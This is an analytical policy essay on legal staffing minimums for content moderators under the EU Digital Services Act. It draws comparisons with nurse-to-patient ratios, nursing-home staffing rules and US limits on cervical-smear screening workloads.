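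With the staff X reported in November 2023, this queue would have prevented an average of 24.5% of users' engagement with hateful tweets across the six languages for which X gave staff numbers. English, French and German users would have benefited noticeably, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese tweets would have remained practically unmoderated.

About 1,000 moderators would have removed most exposure to hate in German, while Arabic would have needed at least ten times as many for a similar result. Arabic had more content to review, and the classifier was worse at ranking hateful Arabic tweets near the top. A legal minimum based only on the number of speakers would give two languages of equal size the same number of moderators, even if poorer ranking in one meant that reviewers had to read far more innocent posts to find each violation.

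Money was not the main obstacle. The researchers estimated that an 80% reduction for German would cost about $21 million a year, based on an hourly wage of $20 adjusted for local purchasing power. They meant their assumptions about review time to be cautious, so the true cost could be lower.

A simulated queue only models what moderators could do, and Twitter's actual moderation was much less orderly. Five months after the tweets appeared, 80% of the hateful ones were still online, and violent hate was no more likely to have disappeared than the rest. More staff would have helped only if Twitter had also given them the right tweets to read.

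### The cuts at X

After Elon Musk bought Twitter (now X) in October 2022, news media reported that the company had fired a large share of its moderators. Its first DSA report, a year later, listed all 2,294 remaining moderators under English. It listed two for Italian and one each for Croatian, Dutch, Latvian and Polish, according to the Daily Dot, although X had 14 million users in Poland. The company said it had based its hiring on the languages most common in the reports its moderators reviewed. That method can perpetuate gaps in language coverage, because users who get no response in their own language may stop reporting posts.

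In December 2023 the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, partly over content moderation. X's next report showed that the company had cut its moderation team by almost 20% since October 2023 and reduced its coverage of EU languages from 11 to seven (European Commission, *Commission requests information from X on decreasing content moderation resources*, 2024). On 8 May 2024 the Commission demanded details and internal documents about X's moderation resources and gave it nine days to supply them. The Commission can fine a company for a false or misleading answer.

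Very few people account for the fall from 11 languages to seven. Three of the four missing languages, Croatian, Latvian and Polish, had one moderator each in the first report and none in the second. Those three moderators may have left, or they may have stayed and no longer been listed under those languages. The cut in total staff affected far more moderators, but its size is uncertain. The number listed for English fell by 32%, from 2,294 to 1,570, whereas the Commission's figure for the cut is 20%.

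The Commission then moved faster on other parts of the case. Its preliminary findings of July 2024 covered deceptive design, advertising transparency and researchers' access to data, and left the investigation of illegal content open, as Slaughter and May's *European Commission finds X in breach of the DSA* notes. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for breaching transparency duties. The EU accepted X's proposed remedies for those breaches on 15 July 2026, according to Satellifacts' *DSA : Bruxelles accepte les mesures correctives du réseau social X* (2026). Law360 reports that Musk is trying to have the fine overturned and that the US government has announced it will join the case.

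In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask Grok, the chatbot built into the platform, to undress people in photographs, including children. On 26 January 2026, the European Commission announced another investigation, which would examine whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service (*Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under Digital Services Act*, 2026).

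*Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot was growing towards more than 80 million monthly users. None of X's three annual risk assessments mentioned Grok. A company that leaves a product out of its risk assessment could also leave that product's safety staff out of its moderation figures, and readers would not notice. The Grok investigation was still undecided on 3 December 2026.

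The Commission learned from X's disclosures about a cut in moderation staff that outsiders might otherwise have learned about only from leaks, and this led to a formal demand for documents within about two months. But the fine that followed was for other breaches. Because the law sets no minimum staffing level, the Commission would have to show that the remaining staff were inadequate for the risks, which takes much more evidence than comparing two reports.

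A recent case against Meta suggests how the Commission might use staffing in such an argument. On 3 December 2026, the Commission provisionally found that Meta had failed to protect users of Facebook and Instagram from fraudulent advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists "adequate training and resources" for the people who review advertisements among the possible remedies, but gives no number. The Commission starts from the millions of scam advertisements that reached users, then treats staffing as one of several ways to reduce them.

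### Whether the cuts made X more harmful

After the October 2022 takeover, X lost moderators, and its new owner reinstated suspended accounts and relied more on Community Notes, a system in which users attach corrections to posts. Some users also left and others joined. Comparing hate speech before and after the takeover measures the combined effect of these changes, so an increase would not by itself show that the loss of moderators caused it.

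The staff cuts may have made moderation worse, but it was not good before Musk's takeover either. Tonneau and colleagues sampled tweets from five weeks before the takeover, so the old moderation team had roughly a month to deal with them, but it did not promptly remove the most obvious violent hate. Leaving out the accounts that Musk later reinstated did not change the results. An earlier estimate for English tweets from 2020 was lower still, with 3.6% of hateful tweets gone after a month.

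In the language cuts of 2024, Polish lost its only moderator while Dutch kept one. Researchers could compare the change in hateful posts in the two languages, but the effect of one moderator among 14 million Polish users would be far too small to detect. A convincing study would need a platform to add or remove hundreds of moderators in some languages and leave others alone, preferably choosing the languages at random.

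### The case for a minimum in each language

Facebook in Myanmar is the best-known example of a platform entering a market without enough staff who understand the language. The company also lacked adequate tools, and hate speech against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, spread largely unchecked before and during the mass violence against them. Facebook hired more Burmese speakers after a United Nations inquiry publicly linked social media to the killings.

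Advertising in Myanmar earned Facebook little, so the company had little commercial reason to act sooner. A law that required a platform to employ a minimum number of people who read Burmese before it could grow beyond a certain size would have forced Facebook to hire them before the violence. Inspectors could easily have enforced it by testing whether employees read Burmese.

The effect of the new staff is less clear. After the international criticism, Facebook also removed speech that many people considered legitimate. In Ethiopia, Facebook supported Amharic, the most widely used language, but posts in Amharic still encouraged attacks on Oromo and Tigrayan people. Ethiopia has more than 70 languages, so requiring a minimum number of moderators for each would be expensive. A minimum for Amharic alone could leave Oromo and Tigrinya speakers with moderators who do not understand them or who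 take a side in the conflict.

The DSA does not apply in either country. Within the EU, its language breakdown covers only official languages, so platforms do not have to count moderators for Arabic or Turkish, which millions of EU residents speak.

The Center for Social Media, Tech and Democracy recommends a minimum number of moderators for each country in which a large platform operates, but does not specify the number. If the EU had required one moderator for every 100,000 users in 2024, Facebook would have needed 44 Danish speakers for its users in Denmark, but it had six, shared with Instagram. YouTube would have needed 52 and had 18, while TikTok would have needed 14 and had 27. LinkedIn, where people mostly discuss their careers, would have needed as many as TikTok because both had 1.4 million Danish users, even though TikTok's videos probably cause more trouble.

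A minimum of one person per language would avoid that expense, but X met that standard for Polish in 2023. A useful minimum has to ensure that someone is on duty when a crisis begins. To have one Hungarian reader available around the clock, a platform needs at least five people, since a week has 168 hours and a full-time employee works about 40 of them, before holidays and sickness. The hours to be covered are a more defensible basis for a minimum than the size of the user base, and they stay the same when the classifier improves.

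### Whether AI can replace native reviewers

Machine translation lets a moderator in Dublin read a Hungarian post, and multilingual models can classify it without translation. If these tools work well, requiring a minimum number of moderators for each language makes platforms pay for people they hardly need. This argument is plausible, and some of the evidence supports it.

Classifiers are already good at finding posts worth reviewing. In the hate speech study, about half of all hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets that the best classifier for each language scored highest. A reviewer who reads the highest-scoring posts first finds far more violations per hour than one who reads at random, so fewer reviewers can do the same work. The classifiers performed worse in English, the biggest language, than in several other European languages.

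Leaving the final decision to software worked much less well. Tonneau and colleagues found no setting at which a classifier caught most hateful tweets without also flagging a great many that weren't hateful. They also tried GPT-5.1, a large language model that OpenAI released in late 2025, giving it instructions but no worked examples. It found most of the hateful tweets, but few of the tweets it flagged were hateful. The software performed particularly poorly outside the European languages.

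The classifiers mostly went wrong on crude insults that attacked no protected group, and on tweets that quoted hateful words to criticise them. Better models may well fix some of these errors, and a platform can give its software information that researchers lack about the author and the conversation. But even the native speakers agreed with each other only moderately, so part of the difficulty comes from the rule they had to apply.

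Translation can remove what a moderator needs to see. Leaked documents showed that Facebook had used Google Translate to let English-speaking reviewers judge Mandarin posts. Lien and Vishwanath showed four of these posts to Mandarin speakers in Taiwan and the translations to English speakers in the United States, and asked whether each broke typical platform rules. In one case, the original meant roughly "go and die", but the translation read "Monkey". After excluding people who failed an attention check, they had 88 Mandarin and 175 English responses, and the two groups' judgements differed significantly.

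Four posts are a small sample, and people in Taiwan and the United States may disagree about what is offensive even with a perfect translation. Current software would probably translate some of these posts correctly. But the experiment does show why translation errors are hard to notice, since an English-speaking reviewer who sees only the word "Monkey" has no reason to suspect one.

Multilingual systems can also behave very differently from one language to the next for no obvious reason. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025) asked Microsoft's Copilot chatbot the same questions about elections in ten languages and recorded how often its safeguards blocked an answer. For questions about the EU elections, the safeguards blocked 93% of answers in English and 23% in Greek. For the American elections, the lowest rate was 20%, in German, even though German is not a neglected language. A higher rate is not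 necessarily better, since blocking a harmless question may not help the user, but Microsoft presumably did not intend the safeguards to work differently for German speakers.

The gap is wider for languages with little digital text for training models. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025) studied moderation in four such languages: Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. *Think Outside the Data* (2025) argues that more text alone will not close the gap. For example, companies often moderate videos by analysing captions and transcripts, so transcription errors in less common languages carry over into the decision. Tech Policy Press' *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap* suggests that smaller models built by local developers for African or Asian languages may be a cheaper remedy.

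Relying on users instead of employees does not avoid the problem. X publishes a Community Note only after people with different political views have rated it as helpful. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out in its study of posts in Greek that a small language may have too few raters for that, even if they represent a fair range of opinion.

On this evidence, AI reduces the number of native reviewers a platform needs for routine cases. The case for having none is weaker, especially outside the large European languages. A rule could take account of both findings by letting platforms employ fewer reviewers where they can prove that their software is accurate, but someone would have to produce that proof.

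### Checking accuracy also takes native speakers

To measure how often its software is wrong in Hungarian, a platform has to compare the software's decisions with correct ones made by people who know Hungarian. A second model can't replace these people, because it may make the same mistakes as the software. Tonneau and colleagues needed trained native speakers of all eight languages they studied to evaluate the classifiers.

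Some of platforms' accuracy figures for each language are puzzling. LinkedIn reported figures for 22 official languages for late 2025, but in spring 2024 it had moderators for only nine. Perhaps it has since hired moderators for many more languages or used outside graders. If it graded translations instead, its figures may contain the same errors they are supposed to reveal.

Checking removals takes few people. To estimate the share of Hungarian removals that were correct to within three percentage points, with 95% confidence, a platform needs a random sample of at most 1,067 removed posts. If three people each spend two minutes grading every post, the work takes 107 hours. The five Hungarian readers at the imaginary platform could finish it in less than four days.

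Missed violations are harder to measure. Of the tweets from 2022, 0.29% were hateful. At that rate, finding 1,000 hateful posts in a random sample would require reading about 345,000 posts. At two minutes each, that is 11,500 hours of work, or more than a year of full-time work for the five readers. They could save time by reading only the posts that the classifier scored highest, but they would miss the hateful posts that it had scored as harmless.

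## Staffing minimums in hospitals and nursing homes

Several governments have required hospitals or nursing homes to employ more nurses, and researchers have studied what happened to the patients. These studies are more direct evidence about staffing minimums than the DSA provides. The DSA does not require any platform to hire more moderators, so we cannot learn from it whether a legal minimum would lead to better decisions.

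### How the hospital ratios work

California passed its law in 1999, and the ratios took effect in January 2004. They cap the number of patients a hospital may assign to one nurse at two in intensive care, three in labour and delivery, four in paediatrics, five in medical and surgical wards and six in psychiatry. Licensed vocational nurses, who have less training than registered nurses, also count towards the ratios.

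*The Effect of Hospital Nurse Staffing on Patient Health Outcomes* (Cook, Gaynor and colleagues, 2010) reports that California could only demand a plan of action from a hospital that broke its nurse staffing ratios, with no fine and no deadline. Most hospitals complied anyway. *Implications of the California Nurse Staffing Mandate for Other States* (Aiken, Sloane and colleagues, 2010) used a 2006 survey of nurses and found that 88% of those on California's medical and surgical wards had cared for five patients or fewer on their last shift. The share was 33% in Pennsylvania and 19% in New Jersey, neither of which had such a law.

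Hospitals do not always comply with staffing minimums, even though inspectors can count nurses. South Korean law requires two nurses for every five patients, but *Association between the bed-to-nurse ratio and 30-day post-discharge mortality* found that about a third of the hospitals in its sample did not meet this minimum.

Queensland, Australia, introduced nurse-to-patient ratios in 27 public hospitals in July 2016. *RN4CAST Australia* (Aiken, McHugh and colleagues, 2021) explains that adult medical and surgical wards there must average one nurse for every four patients in the morning and afternoon and one for every seven at night. Because the ratio is an average, a ward can give an experienced nurse five patients and a newcomer three.

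### Staffing and deaths in California

Cook and colleagues followed 294 California hospitals from 2000 to 2006. Their main outcome was "failure to rescue", the share of patients who die after developing a serious complication in hospital, such as pneumonia or sepsis. Attentive nurses should notice such complications early. The table groups the hospitals by their staffing before the law and compares 2000–2002 with 2005–2006.

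| Patients per nurse before the law | Hospitals | Change in patients per nurse | Change in failure to rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 6 | 53 | 7.06 to 4.71 | 17.7% to 15.5% |
| 5 to 6 | 94 | 5.43 to 4.27 | 17.1% to 13.9% |
| 4 to 5 | 96 | 4.57 to 3.90 | 16.8% to 12.9% |
| 4 or fewer | 51 | 3.44 to 3.45 | 16.0% to 12.7% |

The worst-staffed hospitals cut their nurses' workloads by a third, but their failure-to-rescue rate fell less than that of any other group, including the best-staffed hospitals, which changed almost nothing.

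Hospitals with few nurses may also have older equipment or worse managers, so the researchers wanted to isolate the staffing changes that the law had caused. They used each hospital's distance from the required ratio in 2000 to predict how much its staffing would change. They then estimated

Δ*F* = *β*₀ + *β*₁Δ*P* + *β*₂Δ*X* + error

Here Δ*F* is the change in failure to rescue, Δ*P* is the predicted change in patients per nurse, and Δ*X* covers changes in the number of patients, how ill they were and the share of registered nurses. If heavier workloads cause deaths, *β*₁ should be positive.

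The estimate was −0.0006, with a standard error of 0.0052, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1.1 to +1.0 percentage points for each additional patient per nurse. Before the law, hospitals with one more patient per nurse had a failure-to-rescue rate about 0.3 points higher. A true effect of that size is well within the interval, so Cook and colleagues could have missed a small benefit.

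The researchers also meant to study bedsores, which develop when nobody turns an immobile patient often enough. But the reported rate of bedsores in the best-staffed hospitals rose from 2.2% in 2000 to 3.2% in 2006, while staffing there hardly changed. They suspected that nurses in well-run wards had become better at diagnosing sores patients already had on arrival, and they dropped the measure. A platform that hires more reviewers may similarly find more violations and appear to have got worse.

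A later study, *How do hospitals respond to input regulation?* (Raja, 2023), followed hospitals for longer and compared Californian hospitals that were below the required ratio with those already above it. The law added 58 minutes of nursing per patient per day in the understaffed hospitals, or 36 minutes without adjusting for how ill the patients were. Over a third of the added time came from licensed vocational nurses, and the registered nurses were probably younger and less experienced. The wage bill per patient day rose by 9%.

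Heart attack patients in these hospitals went home 5% sooner, after an average stay of about six days, and were no more likely to return within 30 days. Raja concludes that they recovered faster because their care had improved. Deaths in hospital did not change.

The understaffed hospitals also cut their capacity by 16 beds, or 14%. A hospital can improve its ratio by reducing the number of patients as well as by hiring nurses. *The labor market effects of California's minimum nurse staffing law* (2013) also finds that ratios rose substantially in the hospitals' financial data, but it notes little evidence that the law attracted more nurses to hospital work.

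### Deaths across three states and in Queensland

Aiken and colleagues linked their survey of 22,336 nurses to the records of 1.1 million surgical patients in 444 hospitals. They adjusted for the patients' age, other illnesses and type of surgery, and for the hospitals' size, technology and teaching role. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 13% higher odds of death within 30 days in California, 10% in New Jersey and 6% in Pennsylvania. They estimated from their model that if hospitals in the other two states had matched California's average workload, New Jersey would have had 222 fewer deaths out of 1,598, and Pennsylvania 264 fewer out of 2,479.

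These figures come from comparing hospitals at one time. Aiken and colleagues had no measurements from before the law, so they cannot show that it saved anyone, and they acknowledge that they cannot establish cause and effect. Hospitals that employ more nurses may also have better surgeons, which could explain some of the difference.

Queensland offered a better test because the law covered only some hospitals. *Effects of nurse-to-patient ratio legislation on nurse staffing and patient mortality* (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2021) compared the 27 regulated hospitals with 28 others that treated similar patients. The data cover about 232,000 patients before the law and 257,000 two years after it began. The odds of death within 30 days fell by 11% in the regulated hospitals (95% confidence interval 5% to 16%) and rose by 7% in the others, though that increase could have been due to chance.

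Each reduction of one patient per nurse lowered the odds of death by 7%, with an interval from 1% to 14%. The researchers estimated that the regulated hospitals avoided 145 deaths and more than 29,000 days of hospital care. Shorter stays and fewer readmissions saved more than twice the cost of the extra nurses.

Staffing probably explains only part of this improvement. The regulated hospitals reduced the odds of death by about 17% compared with the other hospitals. If having one fewer patient per nurse lowers the odds by 7%, a 17% reduction would require about 2.5 fewer patients per nurse. Queensland hospitals averaged 5.52 patients per nurse before the law (McHugh, Aiken and colleagues, 2020, *Case for hospital nurse-to-patient ratio legislation in Queensland, Australia, hospitals*), and the regulated hospitals had 4.37 afterwards (Wang and Guo, 2021, *Greater nurse staffing may improve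 patient outcomes and reduce costs*), so the actual reduction was probably only about one patient per nurse. Chance or other improvements at the regulated hospitals may account for some of the rest.

The study also had only one measurement before the law and one after, so it cannot show whether deaths in the two groups were already diverging. Its staffing figures come from surveys that about 30% of nurses answered, and only 36 of the 55 hospitals had enough responses for a reliable figure.

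### Why the studies disagree

The choice of comparison group explains much of the disagreement. Aiken and colleagues compared well-staffed with poorly staffed hospitals, so other advantages of the well-staffed ones could make the effect of nurse staffing look larger than it was. Cook and colleagues removed lasting differences between hospitals by looking at changes within each one, but the law covered every hospital they studied. Even hospitals that already complied reduced workloads, so the groups differed less and a benefit was harder to detect. In Queensland, researchers could compare regulated hospitals with unregulated ones, but the government had not chosen the regulated ones at random.

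Starting staffing levels explain less. An extra nurse should help most where each nurse has the most patients, and Aiken and colleagues cite research on heart attack patients in the 1990s that found this pattern. Before its law, California averaged 5.08 patients per nurse, which was not far from Queensland's average, though the two were measured differently. California's worst-staffed hospitals started at 7.06 patients per nurse and still showed no special improvement.

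The studies also measured different outcomes. Raja argues that deaths in hospital are a poor test of California's law because most critically ill patients die in intensive care, where state ratios had applied since the 1970s. Queensland's researchers used death records, so they could count patients who died after going home. The benefits may also take time to appear. In Raja's data, the reduction in length of stay grew from 2.6% in the first year to 6.9% after three years, and Cook and colleagues' data ended in 2006.

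At California's failure-to-rescue rate of about 17%, the effect Aiken and colleagues found there would be nearly two percentage points for each additional patient per nurse, well outside Cook and colleagues' confidence interval. An effect like Queensland's would be about one point, at the very edge of that interval. These figures are only approximate because the studies define their outcomes differently, but most of the evidence is compatible with a modest benefit from more nurses and harder to reconcile with a large one.

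### Meeting the minimum with cheaper staff

State minimums for nursing homes usually set hours of care per resident per day, which a home calculates by dividing the hours its staff work each day by the number of residents. Nurse aides, who have much less training than registered nurses, provide most of the care.

A minimum staffing law forces the largest increases on the nursing homes furthest below the minimum, so if more staffing improves care, those homes should also improve the most. Matsudaira (2014) tested this in *Government Regulation and the Quality of Healthcare*. Aide hours rose by 10% on average and by up to 30% in some homes, but Matsudaira found no effect on residents' health or on the overall quality of the homes.

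Chen and Grabowski (2014), in *Intended and Unintended Consequences of Minimum Staffing Standards for Nursing Homes*, found a more favourable result in California and Ohio. They compared homes in those two states with homes in states that had no minimum, using more than 45,000 yearly observations from 1996 to 2006, according to McKnight's, a trade publication. Nursing hours per resident rose by 5%. Inspectors found fewer severe deficiencies, and some conditions that need intensive nursing became less common.

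The homes also saved money by adding mostly cheaper staff, since the laws counted every hour of direct care equally, and the share of professional nurses fell. In addition, they cut workers who provided no direct care and so did not count toward the minimums.

Suppose a nursing home needs 20 more hours of care a day to meet the legal minimum, and an aide costs $20 an hour and a registered nurse $45. Aides would cost $400 a day and nurses $900, and either would satisfy the law. If the home hires aides and cuts $400 a day from its spending on cleaners or kitchen staff, it complies at no net cost, but the aides may end up doing some of the cleaning.

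Hospitals were less able to do this. Raja found that Californian hospitals made only limited cuts to other staff and equipment, perhaps because state licensing rules restrict who may do a nurse's work. But in the survey by Aiken and colleagues, 34% of Californian nurses reported that their hospital used fewer unlicensed care workers than before the law, and 27% reported less support from staff such as cleaners and clerks.

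Substituting assistants for registered nurses could seriously harm patients if assistants cannot do nurses' work. *Consensus Development Project (CDP)*, an overview of research on nurse staffing, describes an English study that followed wards day by day for three years. A patient's risk of death rose by 3% for every day with fewer registered nurses than the ward's average. Deaths were also higher when a ward had unusually few or unusually many assistants. Wards may call in extra assistants when nurses are missing or patients are sicker, so the assistants may not have caused the additional deaths.

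### Payroll records against self-reports

American nursing homes used to report two weeks of their own staffing figures around the time of the annual inspection, and they had an incentive to make those weeks look good. The federal government now collects daily hours from payroll records, which auditors can check against the wages the home paid.

In *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations*, Geng, Stevenson and Grabowski (2019) compared nursing homes' payroll records with the staffing levels the homes had reported themselves. The payroll records generally showed fewer staff. They also showed that staffing varied widely from day to day, was low at weekends and rose around inspections.

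An average can hide such swings even when every figure is accurate. A home with 100 residents could provide 380 hours of care on each weekday and 268 on Saturday and Sunday. Its weekly average would be 3.48 hours per resident per day, but residents would get only 2.68 hours a day at the weekend. A rule that applies to every day or shift prevents this but requires more checking.

Payroll data are also limited, because they show that the home paid somebody but not whether that person spent the day on paperwork or training. Cook and colleagues had the same problem with hospital data, which did not separate hours with patients from administrative hours.

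### The federal minimum of 2024

In May 2024 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the main American public health insurance programmes, set the first nationwide numerical staffing minimum for nursing homes. A home had to provide 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, including at least 0.55 from registered nurses and 2.45 from aides. A home with 100 residents would need 348 hours a day, with at least 55 from registered nurses, at least 245 from aides, and the other 48 from any nursing staff. A registered nurse also had to be on site at all times.

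The separate minimum for registered nurses limited the substitution that Chen and Grabowski had found, but it did not protect cleaners and other support staff.

Republican-led states and industry groups sued, as Bloomberg Government's *HHS Moves to Kill Biden-Era Nursing Home Staffing Standards* (2025) recounts. In 2025 a federal court in Texas struck down the hourly minimums and the round-the-clock requirement. It relied on the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. A federal court in Iowa also struck down both rules in June.

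In a law of 4 July 2025, Congress barred CMS from enforcing the minimums until 30 September 2034. In December, CMS repealed them, effective 2 February 2026. In *Repeal of Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities* (2025), CMS argued that uniform numbers ignored differences in local labour supply and residents' needs, and that rural and tribal homes might have had to close. The agency restored the older requirement of a registered nurse for eight consecutive hours a day, which regulators can waive in some cases.

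The evidence on closures is more reassuring than CMS's argument suggests. Penn LDI's *The Long-Term Care Experiment Everyone is Watching* cites a study of state minimums from 2010 to 2023 by Werner, Chen, Coe and Olenski, which found that staffing rose with minimal impact on finances and closures. But the federal minimum may have required more staffing than many states' minimums did. ASPE, the US health department's policy research office, once studied eight states and found minimums of about three hours in three of them. A home that can afford three hours may not be able to afford three and a half, particularly where few nurses live nearby.

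The federal rule never took effect, so nobody knows what it would have achieved. The Senate Finance Committee Minority Staff's *Republicans' Plot Against Nursing Home Residents and Families* (2026), a partisan report by Democrats, cites a projection by University of Pennsylvania researchers that the rule would have saved 13,000 lives a year. Matsudaira's results are a reason to be cautious about an estimate that large.

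As of December 2026, nursing homes have no federal minimum for staffing hours per resident. Senate Democrats have introduced a bill to restore the staffing requirements, but it faces strong opposition. In October, CMS (2026) and the states launched a $275 million programme that offers nurses up to $40,000 in student loan repayment for working in nursing homes. The programme may ease the shortage that made the minimum hard to meet, but it does not require any home to hire.

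The repeal left two other parts of the 2024 rule in place, according to Manatt's *Trump Administration Repeals Minimum Staffing Standards for Long-Term Care Facilities*. Homes must still assess what resources their residents need, and the public will still learn how much of Medicaid's payments goes to care staff. The DSA imposes similar planning and disclosure duties on platforms.

### Applying the evidence to reviewers

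Substitution would probably be a bigger problem in content moderation than in hospitals. Reviewing posts requires no licence, so a platform is more like a nursing home. It could meet a minimum headcount with the cheapest reviewers and pay for them by dismissing staff who don't count toward the minimum, such as the engineers who maintain its classifiers or the people who check reviewers' decisions. Separate minimums for each language would help, just as the separate minimum for registered nurses would have, but platforms could still cut the uncounted jobs.

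Misreporting should be easier to catch on a platform, because its software can record who opened each post and when. An inspector could compare the reported number of Hungarian reviewers with the payroll and the log, and could also use the log to check whether anyone was working on the Hungarian queue on a Sunday night.

The effect of extra staff on results is much harder to transfer from nursing to software oversight. Nurses deliver the care themselves, and with more time they can notice a fever or turn an immobile patient, who needs turning however good the hospital's equipment is. A reviewer who checks software improves the result only when the software is wrong and the reviewer notices. If software gets 200 of every 10,000 decisions wrong, reviewers can correct at most 200 mistakes, and better software that makes only 50 lowers that limit to 50.

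The financial incentives differ as well. Queensland's government paid for the extra nurses and also ran the public hospitals that saved money on shorter stays. A platform pays its reviewers, but most of the benefit goes to users who are spared a threat or the loss of a legitimate post. The platform therefore has less reason to make good use of staff the law forces it to hire.

The greatest difference is volume. A hospital has a limited number of beds, and a patient it turns away can complain or go elsewhere. A platform decides how many posts its classifiers send to reviewers. The imaginary platform has 500 reviewers and 200,000 flagged posts a day, or 400 posts for each reviewer. If a law allowed only 300, the platform could employ 667 reviewers, or keep 500 and make the classifier less sensitive so that it flagged 150,000 posts. Users would have no way of knowing about the 50,000 posts that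 no longer reached a reviewer.

The queue can also grow much faster than any hospital. If it doubled to 400,000 posts a day, a daily limit of 300 per reviewer would require about 1,333 reviewers, while the software could process the extra posts at little cost. A fixed minimum of 700 reviewers would cost no more than before, but each reviewer would have about 571 posts a day.

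## Minimum review time and workload limits

Judging a team of reviewers by its size requires knowing how long they spend on each case. Lawmakers can regulate that time directly by setting a minimum number of minutes per case or a maximum number of cases per reviewer per day. If everyone works the same hours, the two rules have the same effect. For example, a reviewer who works 360 minutes a day and may decide at most 360 posts can spend a minute on each.

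### Reviewers, minutes and cases

The number of cases that a team can review in a day is

*cases per day* = *reviewers* × *productive minutes per reviewer* ÷ *minutes per case*

Each reviewer on the imaginary platform has six productive hours. Reviewing all 200,000 flagged posts takes about 556 reviewers at one minute a post, or about 185 at 20 seconds a post. In both cases the platform can truthfully report that a person reviews every flagged post. If the 185 reviewers spent a full minute on each post, they would review 66,600 posts, about a third of the queue.

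A minimum headcount fixes only one of the formula's three terms, so the platform can still change the other two. It could employ all 556 reviewers but have them spend two of their six hours labelling examples to train the classifier, which would leave 40 seconds a post. A minimum review time doesn't oblige the platform to have people review any particular number of posts. With 185 reviewers and a required minute per post, it could leave 133,400 posts to software alone. Lawmakers who care about both review time and the share of cases that people see have to set both, and the number of staff then follows from the formula.

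### The American limit on cervical smears

For more than three decades, the United States has limited the workload of cytotechnologists (laboratory workers trained to examine cells) who screen cervical smears. Their work resembles moderation in that they look through many normal slides for a few abnormal ones, and a missed abnormality may not be discovered for years.

In November 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on "Pap mills", cut-rate laboratories whose screeners had an incentive to rush. Some laboratories paid by the case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day, according to *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010). Congress passed a law on laboratory quality the following year, and a workload limit became central to the rules under it.

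The current text, 42 CFR 493.1274, is in eCFR's *Analytic Systems* (2026), part of the US government's online code of regulations. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, counting the work they do at every laboratory. Those 100 slides must take at least an eight-hour working day, which allows 4.8 minutes a slide. Anyone who examines slides for less than eight hours has a proportionately lower limit:

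*maximum slides* = *hours spent examining slides* × 100 ÷ 8

Four hours therefore allow 50 slides. Without this step, a part-time screener could read 100 slides in a morning. Robert Bredt, who inspects laboratories for the College of American Pathologists, told Paxton that a laboratory with one slide a year could break the limit by reading it in four minutes.

The regulation forbids employers to use the 100-slide maximum as a performance target. Within that maximum, a technical supervisor must set a limit for each screener, based on the screener's past accuracy, and reassess it at least every six months. An inaccurate screener should therefore get fewer slides and more time for each, so the limit on an input depends on a measured outcome.

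Laboratories have made little use of the personal limits. Bredt estimated that 95% to 99% of screeners had theirs set at the maximum. He had also never seen a laboratory catch one of its own screeners exceeding a limit, partly because the usual forms added up slides but not hours. When he found an excess himself, the laboratory had to rescreen every slide from that day. These are one inspector's impressions from 2010, but a federal inspection report from March 2024 also cites a laboratory that had no proper procedures for setting personal limits, reassessing them or reducing them for shorter days (*Summary Statement of Deficiencies*, 2024).

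Gutierrez told a federal advisory committee in *Cytology Workload Issues* (2016) that the number 100 came from expert opinion. New York has had a stricter cap of 80 cervical slides per eight hours, or six minutes per slide. In August 2026 the state proposed raising it to 100 (New York State Department of Health, *Specialty Requirements by Category*, 2026). The state's formula counts only hours spent examining slides, not breaks or other duties, so a screener who spends six and a half hours at the microscope may read up to 65 slides under the current cap and 81 under the proposed one.

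### Rescreening and proficiency tests

The personal limits depend on evidence about accuracy, which the regulation requires laboratories to collect. A senior colleague must re-examine slides from at least 10% of the cervical cases that a cytotechnologist has judged negative, before the laboratory reports those results. The laboratory picks some of these cases at random and includes cases from patients with a higher risk of cancer. When a patient has a serious abnormality, the laboratory must also re-examine any of the patient's normal slides that it still holds from the previous five years. A technical supervisor checks the slides that the cytotechnologist judged abnormal.

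Platforms rarely have to check the posts their reviewers leave up, and the 10% sample is a practical model for doing so, but it is too small to detect modest differences between people. Suppose a screener clears 90 slides a day and colleagues re-examine nine of them, for a total of 1,125 over 125 working days. If 1% of the cleared slides were abnormal, the colleagues would expect to find about 11 misses, compared with about six if the rate were 0.5%, and chance alone could easily produce a difference that small.

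American screeners must also pass proficiency tests, in which they examine slides with known diagnoses. Ann Moriarty, who chaired the College of American Pathologists' committee on cell pathology, told Paxton that people had mostly become better at taking the test. A fair test needs slides on which experts agree, so it leaves out the ambiguous ones that cause trouble in daily work. Early failures may have removed some people who should not have been screening. Moriarty gave workload limits and the checks on past slides much more credit than the test for the improvement in quality since 1988. But laboratories introduced these measures at around the same time, so it is hard to know how much the limits contributed.

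### Counting slides when software selects the cells

In 2003 American regulators approved a machine that scans a slide and shows the screener the areas most likely to contain abnormal cells. If those areas look normal, the screener can clear the slide without examining the rest. The machine's label allowed up to 200 slides a day, and a competing product introduced five years later had a limit of 170. Laboratories and inspectors then disagreed about how to count a slide that a screener had examined both in the selected areas and in full.

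The FDA, the US regulator of medical devices, settled the matter in 2010 by giving each kind of review a weight. The times in the table are calculated from a rate of 100 slides in eight hours.

| Kind of review | Counts as | Implied time |
|---|---|---|
| Only the areas selected by software | 0.5 slide | 2.4 minutes |
| Whole slide | 1 slide | 4.8 minutes |
| Selected areas, then the whole slide | 1.5 slides | 7.2 minutes |

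If a screener checks the selected areas on 120 slides and then examines 26 of them in full, the 94 partly checked slides count as half a slide each (47) and the other 26 as one and a half each (39), for a total of 86 out of the limit of 100. Platforms would need similar weights under any limit on cases per day, since a reviewer who sees only the sentence a classifier highlighted does less work than one who reads the whole conversation.

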